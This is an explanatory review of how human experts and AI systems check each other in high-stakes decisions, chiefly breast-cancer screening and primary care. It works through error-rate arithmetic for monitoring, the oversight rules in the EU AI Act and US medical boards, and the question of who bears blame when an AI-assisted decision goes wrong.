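# How Human Experts and AI Systems Monitor Each Other in High-Stakes Decisions

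## What it means for experts and machines to monitor each other

When a wrong decision can be fatal, organisations often have a second party check it. A radiologist corrects a report drafted by software, software looks for dispensing errors in a pharmacist's work, and a second radiologist reads the same scan as the first. The decider is the person or system whose judgment is checked, and the monitor is the person or system that checks it and can object, block or correct. Experts and machines can each take either role, and in some workflows they take both on the same case.

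### Three directions of monitoring in one mammogram

Germany's breast screening programme offers women aged 50 to 69 a mammogram, a set of four X-ray images. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 of these women at 12 sites. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used viewing software with AI support, and in that group the radiologists and the AI all monitored one another.

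Two radiologists read each mammogram independently as a check on each other, an arrangement known as double reading. If either found it suspicious, both met with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. About 12% of the examinations in the AI group went to such a conference.

Radiologists also checked the software by reading the 59% of examinations it had tagged as normal. They sent 8,032 of these to a conference, recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers, or about 95 recalls for each cancer.

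The machine checked the experts through a safety net, an alert that appeared when a radiologist called an examination normal but the software had scored it as highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspicious region and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues count all 204 as cancers that the programme would otherwise have missed, which is perhaps a little generous, since a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. About 9% of the alerts led to a cancer diagnosis, but nobody had yet followed up the alerts that radiologists rejected, so the share that was correct could be higher.

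Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the group without AI, with similar recall rates. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison depends on a statistical correction for those choices.

A machine can also monitor an expert's mental workload instead of the expert's answer. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes systems that estimate an operator's workload from physiological and behavioural data and adapt the assistance to it.

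### How monitoring designs differ

Designs differ in whether the monitor sees the decider's answer before forming a view. The German software uses both designs. Its "normal" tag appears in the worklist before the radiologist opens the images, while any safety-net alert comes only after the radiologist has reached a verdict. Seeing the answer first saves time. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on one with neither tag nor alert, though the tagged images were presumably easier too. Seeing the answer first also risks automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence or to overlook what the machine did not flag. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the bias created by the tag may even help, by discouraging needless recalls.

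A check is independent if the monitor makes it without first seeing the decider's answer and if its errors are unrelated to the decider's. A hospital can meet the first condition by having two radiologists read a scan separately, but the second is harder to ensure because both may still miss the same faint tumour.

Monitoring arrangements also differ in how many decisions they check. In double reading, a second reader examines every mammogram, whereas the consensus conference reviews only those that at least one reader found suspicious. In MASAI, a large randomised trial of AI in mammography, AI risk scores determined whether one radiologist or two would read a mammogram, according to Lund University. A senior radiologist might instead audit a sample of past diagnoses, which can show how often the decider errs but leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected. Checking only disagreements takes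 less work than checking everything, but it cannot catch an error on which both parties agree.

Oversight also differs in timing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, in which a monitor corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which, for example, a designer watches for declining accuracy over many cases and retrains the system. It adds a compliance layer, in which an officer enforces legal and contractual duties and might order that retraining. A radiologist's correction to a report helps the current patient, while retraining helps only later patients but can remove a whole class of errors that no radiologist would have noticed case by case.

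Finally, a monitor may have the power to advise, to block or to take over. The German safety net only advises, since the radiologist can dismiss the alert. One radiologist's suspicion, however, blocks a "normal" result until the conference has met. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a human monitor needs the causal power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Someone who can only watch lacks causal power, as does someone whose stop button does not work. Taking over requires more knowledge than objecting, since the monitor must understand the situation well enough to continue the task.

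### Misses, false alarms and residual error

EDPS (2025), the data protection supervisor for the European Union's institutions, calls human oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Most of the terms for measuring that impact come from signal detection theory, the study of decisions made on noisy evidence. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust* applies the theory to software that checks pharmacists' work. The software can flag a real error (a hit), fail to flag one (a miss), flag a correct prescription (a false alarm) or leave one unflagged (a correct rejection).

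In monitoring, a miss is a wrong decision that the monitor lets pass, and a false alarm is an objection to a correct decision. Residual error is the share of decisions that are wrong after monitoring, including any that monitoring made wrong.

Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody investigates a case that everyone has cleared. Screening researchers therefore wait to count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds. In MASAI, which randomised 105,934 women, HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The German study required only 200 days of follow-up, which is too short to count interval cancers.

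Five rates determine the residual error. Let e be the decider's error rate. The monitor objects to a share d of the wrong decisions (its detection rate) and to a share f of the right ones (its false-alarm rate). Whoever receives the objections heeds a share a of the true alarms and, wrongly, a share b of the false ones. Then:

residual error = e(1 − d·a) + (1 − e)·f·b

The first term covers wrong decisions that go uncorrected, either because the monitor missed them or because nobody acted on its objection. The second covers right decisions that a false alarm turned into wrong ones. For a yes-or-no decision the formula is exact, since reversing a wrong answer gives the right one. With several possible treatments, it slightly undercounts errors, because a doctor who acts on a true alarm may swap one wrong treatment for another.

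Without a monitor, the error rate would be e, so monitoring helps only if e·d·a exceeds (1 − e)·f·b, that is, if it corrects more errors than it introduces.

In an invented case of 10,000 decisions, let e = 2%, d = 70%, f = 3% and b = 10%. The decider makes 200 errors, and the monitor catches 140 of them. The monitor also objects to 294 of the 9,800 correct decisions, and people wrongly reverse about 29 of those. If people act on every true alarm, about 89 errors remain, 60 that the monitor missed and 29 new ones. If they act on only half of the true alarms, about 159 errors remain, so most of the benefit is lost even though the monitor is just as accurate.

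Giving the monitor more power can increase errors. Suppose it could overrule the decider, so that every alarm took effect and both a and b rose to 100%. The 60 missed errors would remain and all 294 false alarms would become errors, for a total of 354, compared with 200 without monitoring. A block that only sends the case to another judge, as the German conference does, avoids much of this damage.

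### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

In the invented example, only 140 of 434 alarms are true, about a third, even though the monitor wrongly objects to just 3% of right decisions. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so objections to even that small share of them outnumber the true alarms. As the decider improves, the share of alarms that are true falls further. In the table, the monitor stays the same and only the decider's error rate falls.

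| Decider's error rate | Errors before monitoring | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Errors left if people heed every true alarm | Errors left if they heed half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 140 | 294 | 32% | 89 | 159 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 35 | 299 | 10% | 45 | 62 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 14 | 299 | 4% | 36 | 43 |

At an error rate of 0.2%, monitoring raises the number of errors from 20 to 36 even when people heed every true alarm. Monitoring breaks even at an error rate of about 0.43% if they heed every true alarm and about 0.85% if they heed half. These figures treat all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are in medicine. If an uncorrected error did ten times as much harm as a right decision that monitoring turned into a wrong one, the 0.43% break-even point would fall to about 0.04%, and a check that increases the number of errors could still be worthwhile.

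The same arithmetic applies to real warning systems. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms before cancer treatments. Nausea worsened in 9.2% of cases. The system caught 34.5% of those cases, and 28.5% of its nausea alarms were true. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* argues for judging such systems partly by the share of alerts that are true, or by the number of patients staff must examine for each case they detect. By the second measure, the invented monitor requires about three examinations per detected error, and the German safety net produced about eleven alerts per cancer.

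A monitor can raise its detection rate just by objecting more often. Signal detection theory therefore separates how well a judge tells two states of the world apart from how much evidence the judge requires before saying yes, which plain accuracy mixes together. The OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, calls these discriminability and response bias. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies this distinction to people who look for errors in a machine's output.

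*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that, on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, Google's AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers and the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI also flagged 5.7% of the women without cancer, compared with the reader's 4.8%. On the standard index of discriminability, which assumes bell-shaped noise, the AI separated the two groups somewhat better, scoring about 1.7 to the reader's 1.5. It also flagged cases on a little less evidence. The detection rates imply about 17 cancers per 1,000 women over the follow-up period. At that rate, only about one in seven of the women flagged by the AI had cancer, and the proportion was about the same for the reader.

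Designers usually set the alarm threshold low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the many false alarms in safety-related work to a fail-safe approach that aims to miss as few critical events as possible, and *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* finds the same tendency across fields. This looks reasonable for a pharmacy, since a false alarm causes a brief interruption and a miss can give a patient the wrong pill, but it looks less reasonable once people start ignoring the alarms.

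### When a check does harm, and what moves the rates

Human checking can add errors when the AI is already accurate. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify heart sound recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. In the first block of ten recordings, the AI was right about nine. The participants, who made the final decision, averaged about 81%, so their checking nearly doubled the error rate. By the formula above, they must have rejected between a tenth and a fifth of the AI's right answers, depending on how often they caught its one mistake. Ten recordings in a laboratory are weak evidence about hospital practice, but the result is in the direction the formula predicts.

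Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. Under the first, the human and the AI together must do better than the AI alone. Under the second, they must do no worse than the human alone. When the AI makes the decision, the first standard restates the inequality above. The second is easier to meet when the AI is stronger than the human, and a hospital that adopted it could call its oversight a success even if its physicians made the AI's results worse.

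The formula treats its five rates as fixed, but they change, and much of the research on monitoring is about how. Frequent false alarms lower a, because staff learn to ignore alarms, including true ones. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and found mostly negative effects in 30 of them, with some wards switching alarms off altogether. A monitor that shares the decider's blind spots has a lower d for the errors those blind spots cause, and a decider who counts on being checked may grow careless and raise e.

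There are five views on who should check whom. The first is that a human expert should check the machine, and the second is that the machine should check the expert, as the safety net does. The third is that both should judge separately and a fixed rule should combine their answers. The fourth, role separation, gives up checking and has expert and machine each decide alone within their own share of the work. The fifth is that reliability depends more on the whole team and its procedures than on any single pair of decider and monitor. These views rest on different expectations about whether experts can see the machine's errors when they look at its answers, whether checkers tend to fail on the same cases, and whether attention and skill last through months in which the machine is nearly always right. They also differ on what is left for the human check to do when the machine has become the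 better judge, with an e so low that almost every human objection is a false alarm.

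## The view that a human expert should check the machine

European law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, and American medical boards hold physicians responsible for how they use AI's advice. Both assume that a human expert should check the machine, so the machine decides and the expert monitors its decisions. Supporters of this view argue that experts have information about a case that the machine lacks, that experts and machines make different errors, that experts can judge what is fair, and that someone must be accountable for the outcome.

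### The case for a human check

A radiologist reading a brain scan may know that the patient fell last night or takes blood thinners, while the software may have only the images. This knowledge matters most in unusual cases, because the software had few similar examples to learn from. Sterz and colleagues describe a common hope that people judge single or unusual cases better than AI systems do, especially when the decision affects an individual.

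The argument from different errors can hold even when the expert is less accurate than the software. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases and an expert working alone would be wrong in 5%. If the expert corrects half of the software's errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct answers, the final error rate falls to about 1.5%. The check would stop helping if the expert wrongly overturned about 1% of the correct answers. The expert's objections therefore need to fall mostly on wrong answers, and they won't if the expert tends to make mistakes on the same cases as the software.

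Some choices require judgments about fairness as well as accuracy. Software that looks for bleeding in the brain needs an alarm threshold, and whoever sets it decides how many false alarms are worth one bleed found sooner. An expert may also notice that a rule that works well on average treats a particular patient badly. Gaube and colleagues therefore include judgments about justice and fairness in the overseer's job. The argument for expert checking is weaker for unfairness between groups. A radiologist who sees one patient at a time can hardly tell whether the software misses more bleeds in women than in men, and Gaube and colleagues leave that kind of monitoring to people who work with data from many cases.

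Finally, a physician, unlike software, can explain a decision to a patient, testify in court and lose a licence. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, a review of research on patients' views, found widespread worry about who would be responsible for an AI error. It quotes one patient who said that the doctor is always responsible for checking and that the AI is "just a tool". Accountability might also improve the check, since people who must answer for a mistake have a reason to look carefully.

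### Evidence that experts catch errors

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of whether experts notice when a machine is wrong. Call workers there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. A statistical tool shows them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. The workers also hear the caller's account, which the tool does not use. For a time the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed scores that were too high or too low.

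*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the risk scores shown to child welfare workers with corrected scores calculated later. Workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These were real decisions by experienced staff, which makes the finding more persuasive than most laboratory results. But the corrected scores are themselves only estimates, so the study doesn't show whether workers made the right decision about each child. People are also well placed to notice this kind of error, because a score built on wrong inputs can clash with what the worker reads in the file. There may be no such clash when software misreads a pattern in an image.

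Radiologists in the German screening programme also caught cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal, but they raised many false alarms in doing so.

Google researchers Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested one version of the human check in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. Their AI system took histories by text chat from actors playing patients, without giving individual medical advice, and then drafted a case summary, a diagnosis and a treatment plan. A primary care physician reviewed the drafts, could edit them, and remained accountable for the decision. For comparison, nurse practitioners, physician assistants and another group of primary care physicians did the same intake work under the same restrictions, and a physician reviewed their drafts too.

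Across 60 simulated cases, the AI system took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either human group, and the decisions made after physician review were also better. Reviewing the AI's work took physicians less time than full consultations in earlier research. The researchers caution that the restrictions did not match normal practice and probably understated the clinicians' ability. The study is good evidence that physicians can review an AI's work after the interview instead of sitting through it, but weaker evidence that they catch its errors, because physicians reviewed every group's work and the study mainly compared those who prepared the drafts.

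Other results are less favourable. In the heart-sound experiment, physicians and medical students who had the final say did worse than the AI would have done alone, and in many other experiments people have failed to notice that an AI was wrong. Sterz and colleagues call the research on human oversight mixed. They also find it ironic that developers often build these systems to outdo human experts, and organisations then appoint the same experts to oversee them.

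### What an expert needs in order to catch an error

If oversight works only under certain conditions, mixed results are to be expected. Gaube, Langer, Miller and their co-authors set out such conditions in a framework published in March 2026. They treat oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation must assign people to it, train them and give them a place in its procedures. They also distinguish three levels of ambition. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the most demanding level, the person corrects bad outputs and leaves good ones unchanged, so that human and AI together do better than either would alone.

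One of their examples is software that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding. It highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability that the patient has a bleed. Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department with a thin bleed along the inside of the skull, and the software gives it a low probability.

In the real-time layer, a radiologist reads the scan, sees the bleed and corrects the report before the patient goes home. The radiologist also tells the hospital's clinical safety officer, who works in the systemic layer. After reviewing several months of corrections, the officer finds that the software has missed more thin bleeds since the hospital bought a new scanner. The hospital stops using the software on scans from that machine and asks the vendor to retrain it. If the hospital and vendor fail to act, an officer in the compliance layer can order the retraining.

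People in each layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding whether to intervene, intervening if needed, and watching the effect. The layers depend on one another for information. If the radiologist corrects the report and tells nobody, the next patient with a thin bleed faces the same faulty software.

Monitoring has three preconditions, and the case could go wrong at any of them:

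- **Information availability.** The radiologist needs the full set of images and ideally some sign that the new scanner differs from those in the software's training data. A screen that showed only "low probability of bleeding" would leave nothing to check.
- **Information detection.** The radiologist has to notice the bleed. A long queue of scans makes that harder, as does a highlight that draws the eye to a harmless spot elsewhere.
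- **Information interpretation.** The radiologist has to recognise the faint line as blood and conclude that the software is wrong. Someone who has seen the software succeed a hundred times might decide that the line is a flaw in the image. Feedback on past cases can help here, as can clear standards for what counts as an error.

Intervention has two more:

- **Oversight capability.** The radiologist needs the authority to change the report, the skill to write a correct one and the willingness to contradict the software. If two people share the job, they must also agree on who acts.
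- **Intervention feasibility.** There must be something useful left to do. If the software placed the scan at the bottom of the queue and the patient has already gone home, correcting the report is not enough and someone has to call the patient back.

In the formula for residual error, the three monitoring preconditions determine the detection rate, d, and the two intervention preconditions determine a, the share of true alarms that lead to a correction. As a rough illustration, if each of the five held in 90% of cases, independently of the others, the radiologist would detect about 73% of the software's errors but correct only about 59%. Small weaknesses add up, and a hospital that improves only its screens or only its training may see little benefit.

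The framework helps a hospital find weak points, but it does not estimate how often oversight succeeds. Gaube and colleagues applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether it was practical. In the hiring case, they found that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave the work to the other.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classifies as high-risk, including many used in medicine, hiring and public services. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the organisation using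 it to carry out. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

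The first three abilities correspond roughly to the monitoring preconditions of Gaube and colleagues, and the last two to intervention. Article 14 is strongest on intervention, since an inspector can easily confirm that an override function exists and works. Confirming that a radiologist will notice when to use it is harder, and the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias is also modest, because people can know about a bias and still have it.

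Much therefore depends on how authorities test compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist by producing a training record and showing that the software has an override button. An experiment might instead insert known errors into the software's output and count how many the radiologists correct.

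#### The two-person rule

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, in which software identifies people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A recital to the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both people to come from the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator.

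Suppose each person catches 70% of wrong matches. If their errors were unrelated, only 9% of wrong matches would get past both. If they always missed the same ones, 30% would get through, the same as with one person. The true figure is probably in between, because both people start from the match the software proposed and a wrong match often involves two faces that look alike. The rule requires the two to verify separately, but it does not require either to form a view before seeing the software's answer, so neither checks the machine independently.

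The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which applies where EU or national law treats the second check as disproportionate. A wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception can remove the check where an error would do some of the most serious harm.

#### When the rules apply

None of these duties applies yet. They were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) states that the Omnibus was published on 24 July 2026, with entry into force three days later.

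The new start date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification. It is 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices. The later date applies to most radiology software.

Two other provisions could narrow the effect on hospitals. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a hospital might use the same diagnostic software for years without Article 14 applying to it. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit several requirements, including Article 14, where product legislation gives at least equal protection, and must specify those cases by 2 August 2027.

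### Physicians' responsibility for AI

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards that license and discipline physicians, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), a law firm's summary, reports that the policy holds physicians accountable for how they use AI and for the outcomes. It recommends that physicians use AI to supplement, rather than replace, their own medical decisions, and urges the boards to require proficiency with AI. JD Supra notes that the policy is not binding but matters because the boards can regulate physicians.

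One advantage of the policy is clarity, since a patient knows whom to hold responsible and a physician cannot blame the software for a bad decision. However, Payne (2024) reports in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* that the doctor remains responsible even when a hospital or another employer supplies the AI. The doctor may have had no part in choosing the software, setting its alarm threshold or deciding how many scans to read in an hour.

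Some doctors seem to accept the boards' allocation of responsibility. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of respondents held the clinician solely responsible for an adverse event involving AI, and another 48% held the clinician jointly responsible with the hospital, the developer or both. None held the developer solely responsible. This was a pilot survey in one city, so it cannot show what doctors in general think.

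The boards' policy also assumes that a physician is there to make the decision. In 2026 the federation set up a workgroup on AI regulation, with a particular focus on tools that perform clinical functions with little or no direct physician supervision (FSMB, 2026). If no physician supervises such a tool, a rule that holds the supervising physician responsible may not apply to anyone.

### Blame without control

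Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open, but a control panel light suggested to the operators that it had closed, because the light showed only whether the valve had power to open. Much of the blame still fell on the operators. In the terms of Gaube and colleagues, the information they needed was not available, so they could not have monitored the plant reliably just by being careful.

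This is a serious problem for the accountability argument. Holding people responsible can improve only the parts of the check that they control. A radiologist who fears punishment may spend longer on each scan but still cannot see a bleed that the display leaves out. That fear might even make the check worse. If medical boards punish missed diagnoses more readily than needless tests, physicians have a reason to override the software whenever they are in doubt, and false alarms rise.

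Sterz and colleagues argue that three of their conditions for effective oversight (causal power, enough knowledge of the situation and self-control) also make a person morally responsible for the outcome, which gives a way to tell fair accountability from scapegoating. A radiologist who has the images, enough time and the authority to change the report meets these conditions and can reasonably be blamed for a careless reading, but one who must approve a report every few seconds without seeing the images does not meet them, even if oversight is part of the job description. The accountability argument therefore holds only where the human check could work.

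Responsibility should therefore be divided according to what each party controls. The developer can answer for known weaknesses that it failed to disclose, the hospital for staffing and working conditions, and the physician for the judgment on the individual case. Article 14 partly does this by giving providers their own duties. The federation's policy, at least as Payne describes it, places more of the responsibility on the physician.

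Two experiments by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show why hospitals may prefer to keep a physician visible. The experiments, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust*, tested how people respond when medical care injures a patient. The first compared cases that involved AI, a human doctor or both. Participants held the hospital more responsible, and were more inclined to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was.

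The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. In autonomous collaboration, the AI did the main work with limited oversight from the doctor. In sequential collaboration, the AI produced an output for the doctor to review or build on. In interactive collaboration, the doctor made an independent assessment and integrated the AI's input into it. When the collaboration was interactive, participants blamed the hospital significantly less and were less likely to say they would complain.

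These results support the accountability argument in one respect, since people do seem to want a doctor who exercises real judgment rather than merely signing off. But participants were reacting to a description of the doctor's role, which is something hospitals write themselves. A hospital could reduce its share of the blame by advertising close physician involvement while giving its physicians too little time to provide it. The experiments concern blame of the hospital, so the reduction could also mean that some of the blame shifted to the doctor, as Elish warns.

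## The view that the machine should check the human expert

The second view reverses the roles, so that the expert decides and the machine looks for mistakes. Its supporters argue that people struggle to sustain attention in repetitive work. A radiologist in a screening programme, for example, reads hundreds of mammograms a week, nearly all of them normal. Software applies the same threshold to the last image of the day as to the first. It can also check every decision rather than a sample, because each extra check costs very little. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, put the cost of checking a consultation at a chain of Kenyan clinics at about four US cents per patient.

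A machine in this role can also alert the expert only when its output differs from the expert's judgment. The expert then judges each case before seeing the machine's output, which reduces the risk of automation bias, and spends extra time only on the few cases where the two differ. If the machine misses an error, the patient is no worse off than if the expert had worked alone, provided that the expert was not relying on the machine. The machine can add errors only when the expert acts on a false alarm. The expert also remains responsible for the decision, which avoids some of the questions about blame that arise when a machine decides.

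The machine can check the expert only as well as its information allows. A mammogram contains much of what the software needs to look for a tumour, but a doctor's notes leave out whatever the doctor forgot to ask about.

### The safety net in German breast screening

PRAIM, a German screening study by Eisemann and colleagues, tested this arrangement on a very large scale. Before a radiologist opens an examination, the software scores it from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks. One model tags examinations as "normal" and is tuned to miss as few cancers as possible. A different model, tuned to raise few false alarms, runs the safety net, and the developers set its threshold so that about 1.5% of examinations would exceed it.

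The radiologist first reads the images with no marks on them. This reading is not entirely blind, because the missing "normal" tag in the worklist shows that the software did not clear the case. If the radiologist then judges the examination normal but its score was above the threshold, the alert appears. If the radiologist accepts the alert, the case goes to the consensus conference.

| Stage in the AI group | Examinations | Share of the previous stage |
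|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 260,739 | |
| Score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Recall for further tests | 541 | 50% |
| Cancer diagnosis | 204 | 38% |

An alert appeared about once in every 117 examinations. The median reading time was 99 seconds for a safety-net examination and 30 seconds for one with neither tag nor alert, but alerts were rare enough that this added little reading time overall. Much of the safety net's precision came from the people who filtered its alerts. The radiologist removed about half of the cases, and the conference removed about half of the rest. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group.

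Some of the 204 cancers may never have caused harm. Sixty-one were ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. After statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 1.4 cases of DCIS per 1,000 women, compared with 0.8 in the control group. This difference accounts for more than half of the AI group's advantage in detection. The difference in invasive cancers, 5.2 per 1,000 against 4.8, was small enough to be due to chance. Finding DCIS early can prevent an invasive cancer, but it can also lead to surgery for something harmless, and doctors cannot reliably tell from a biopsy which cases would become invasive. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to clarify the balance of benefit and harm.

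PRAIM was also an observational study, in which radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. Some read the examinations tagged "normal" in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They had practical reasons to switch, since marks made in different viewers did not display well together at the conference and, for part of the study, the AI viewer could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the AI group had a larger share of easy cases, with 59% of its examinations classified as "normal", compared with 53% in the control group.

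To adjust for this, the researchers estimated how likely each examination was to be read with AI, based on which radiologists read it and whether the software had classified it as normal. They could do this for both groups because the software had scored every woman's images, even when no radiologist saw the result. They then used overlap weighting, which gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have been in either group and little weight to those from radiologists who almost always or almost never used the AI.

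The weighting changed the results considerably. In the raw data, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After weighting, the detection rates were 6.7 and 5.7, and the recall rates were 37.4 and 38.3. The claim that radiologists found more cancers with AI without recalling more women therefore depends on the weighting. The researchers chose the method after it removed the bias in a simulation. A placebo analysis, which should have shown no effect, showed a difference of only 0.8%, and adding age, breast density and screening round to the model changed little. The weighting still cannot correct for anything unrecorded, such as a shadow that a radiologist noticed before choosing a viewer. A randomised trial of the safety net alone would settle this and separate its effect from that of the "normal" tag,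 which the AI group also received.

### Earlier machine readers

Early machines that checked radiologists had a poor record. Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, note that computer-aided detection, older software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, did well in experiments, but in practice it led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without finding more cancers.

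Their own study added newer software at the end of the screening process at four sites of a Hungarian provider. Two radiologists read each mammogram as usual, and an arbitrator settled any disagreement. If the decision was not to recall the woman but the software flagged her case, another experienced radiologist reviewed the images with the suspicious areas marked. In a first pilot with 3,746 women, the software flagged 396 cases. A senior radiologist recalled six of those women, and all six had cancer.

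The provider then chose a stricter threshold to limit the workload and adopted the system in daily practice. Among 15,953 women, the software flagged 1,186 cases, or 7.4%. The additional reviews led to 48 more recalls and the detection of 11 cancers beyond the 238 that double reading had found. In a simulation with a still stricter threshold, the software flagged only 457 cases, including 10 of those 11 cancers.

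Daily use in Hungary required about 108 reviews per additional cancer, whereas the German safety net required about 11 alerts. Hungary's looser threshold explains part of the gap, but the order of the checks probably explains more. The Hungarian software looked for cancers that two radiologists had already missed, while the German alert could appear before the second radiologist had given an opinion. The Hungarian count is therefore a better measure of what the machine added. Both studies had authors affiliated with the company that made the software.

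### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients, often with no senior colleague to consult. Penda's AI Consult tool sends their notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o language model and returns comments on the case.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the tool. In the first, clinicians had to click a button to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The second runs automatically whenever a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the medication. A green tick means the model found no problem, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician may open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before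 continuing but need not change anything.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool flagged his raised heart rate and advised her to check his heart. When she did, she heard a whoosh, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have missed the defect without the alert.

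To find out whether such cases were typical, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than those without it.

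Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that the physician reviewers found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it. For treatment errors the rates were about 57% and 49%, so even with a machine checking every visit, about half of the treatment plans contained what the reviewers considered a meaningful error. These rates are rough because the reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

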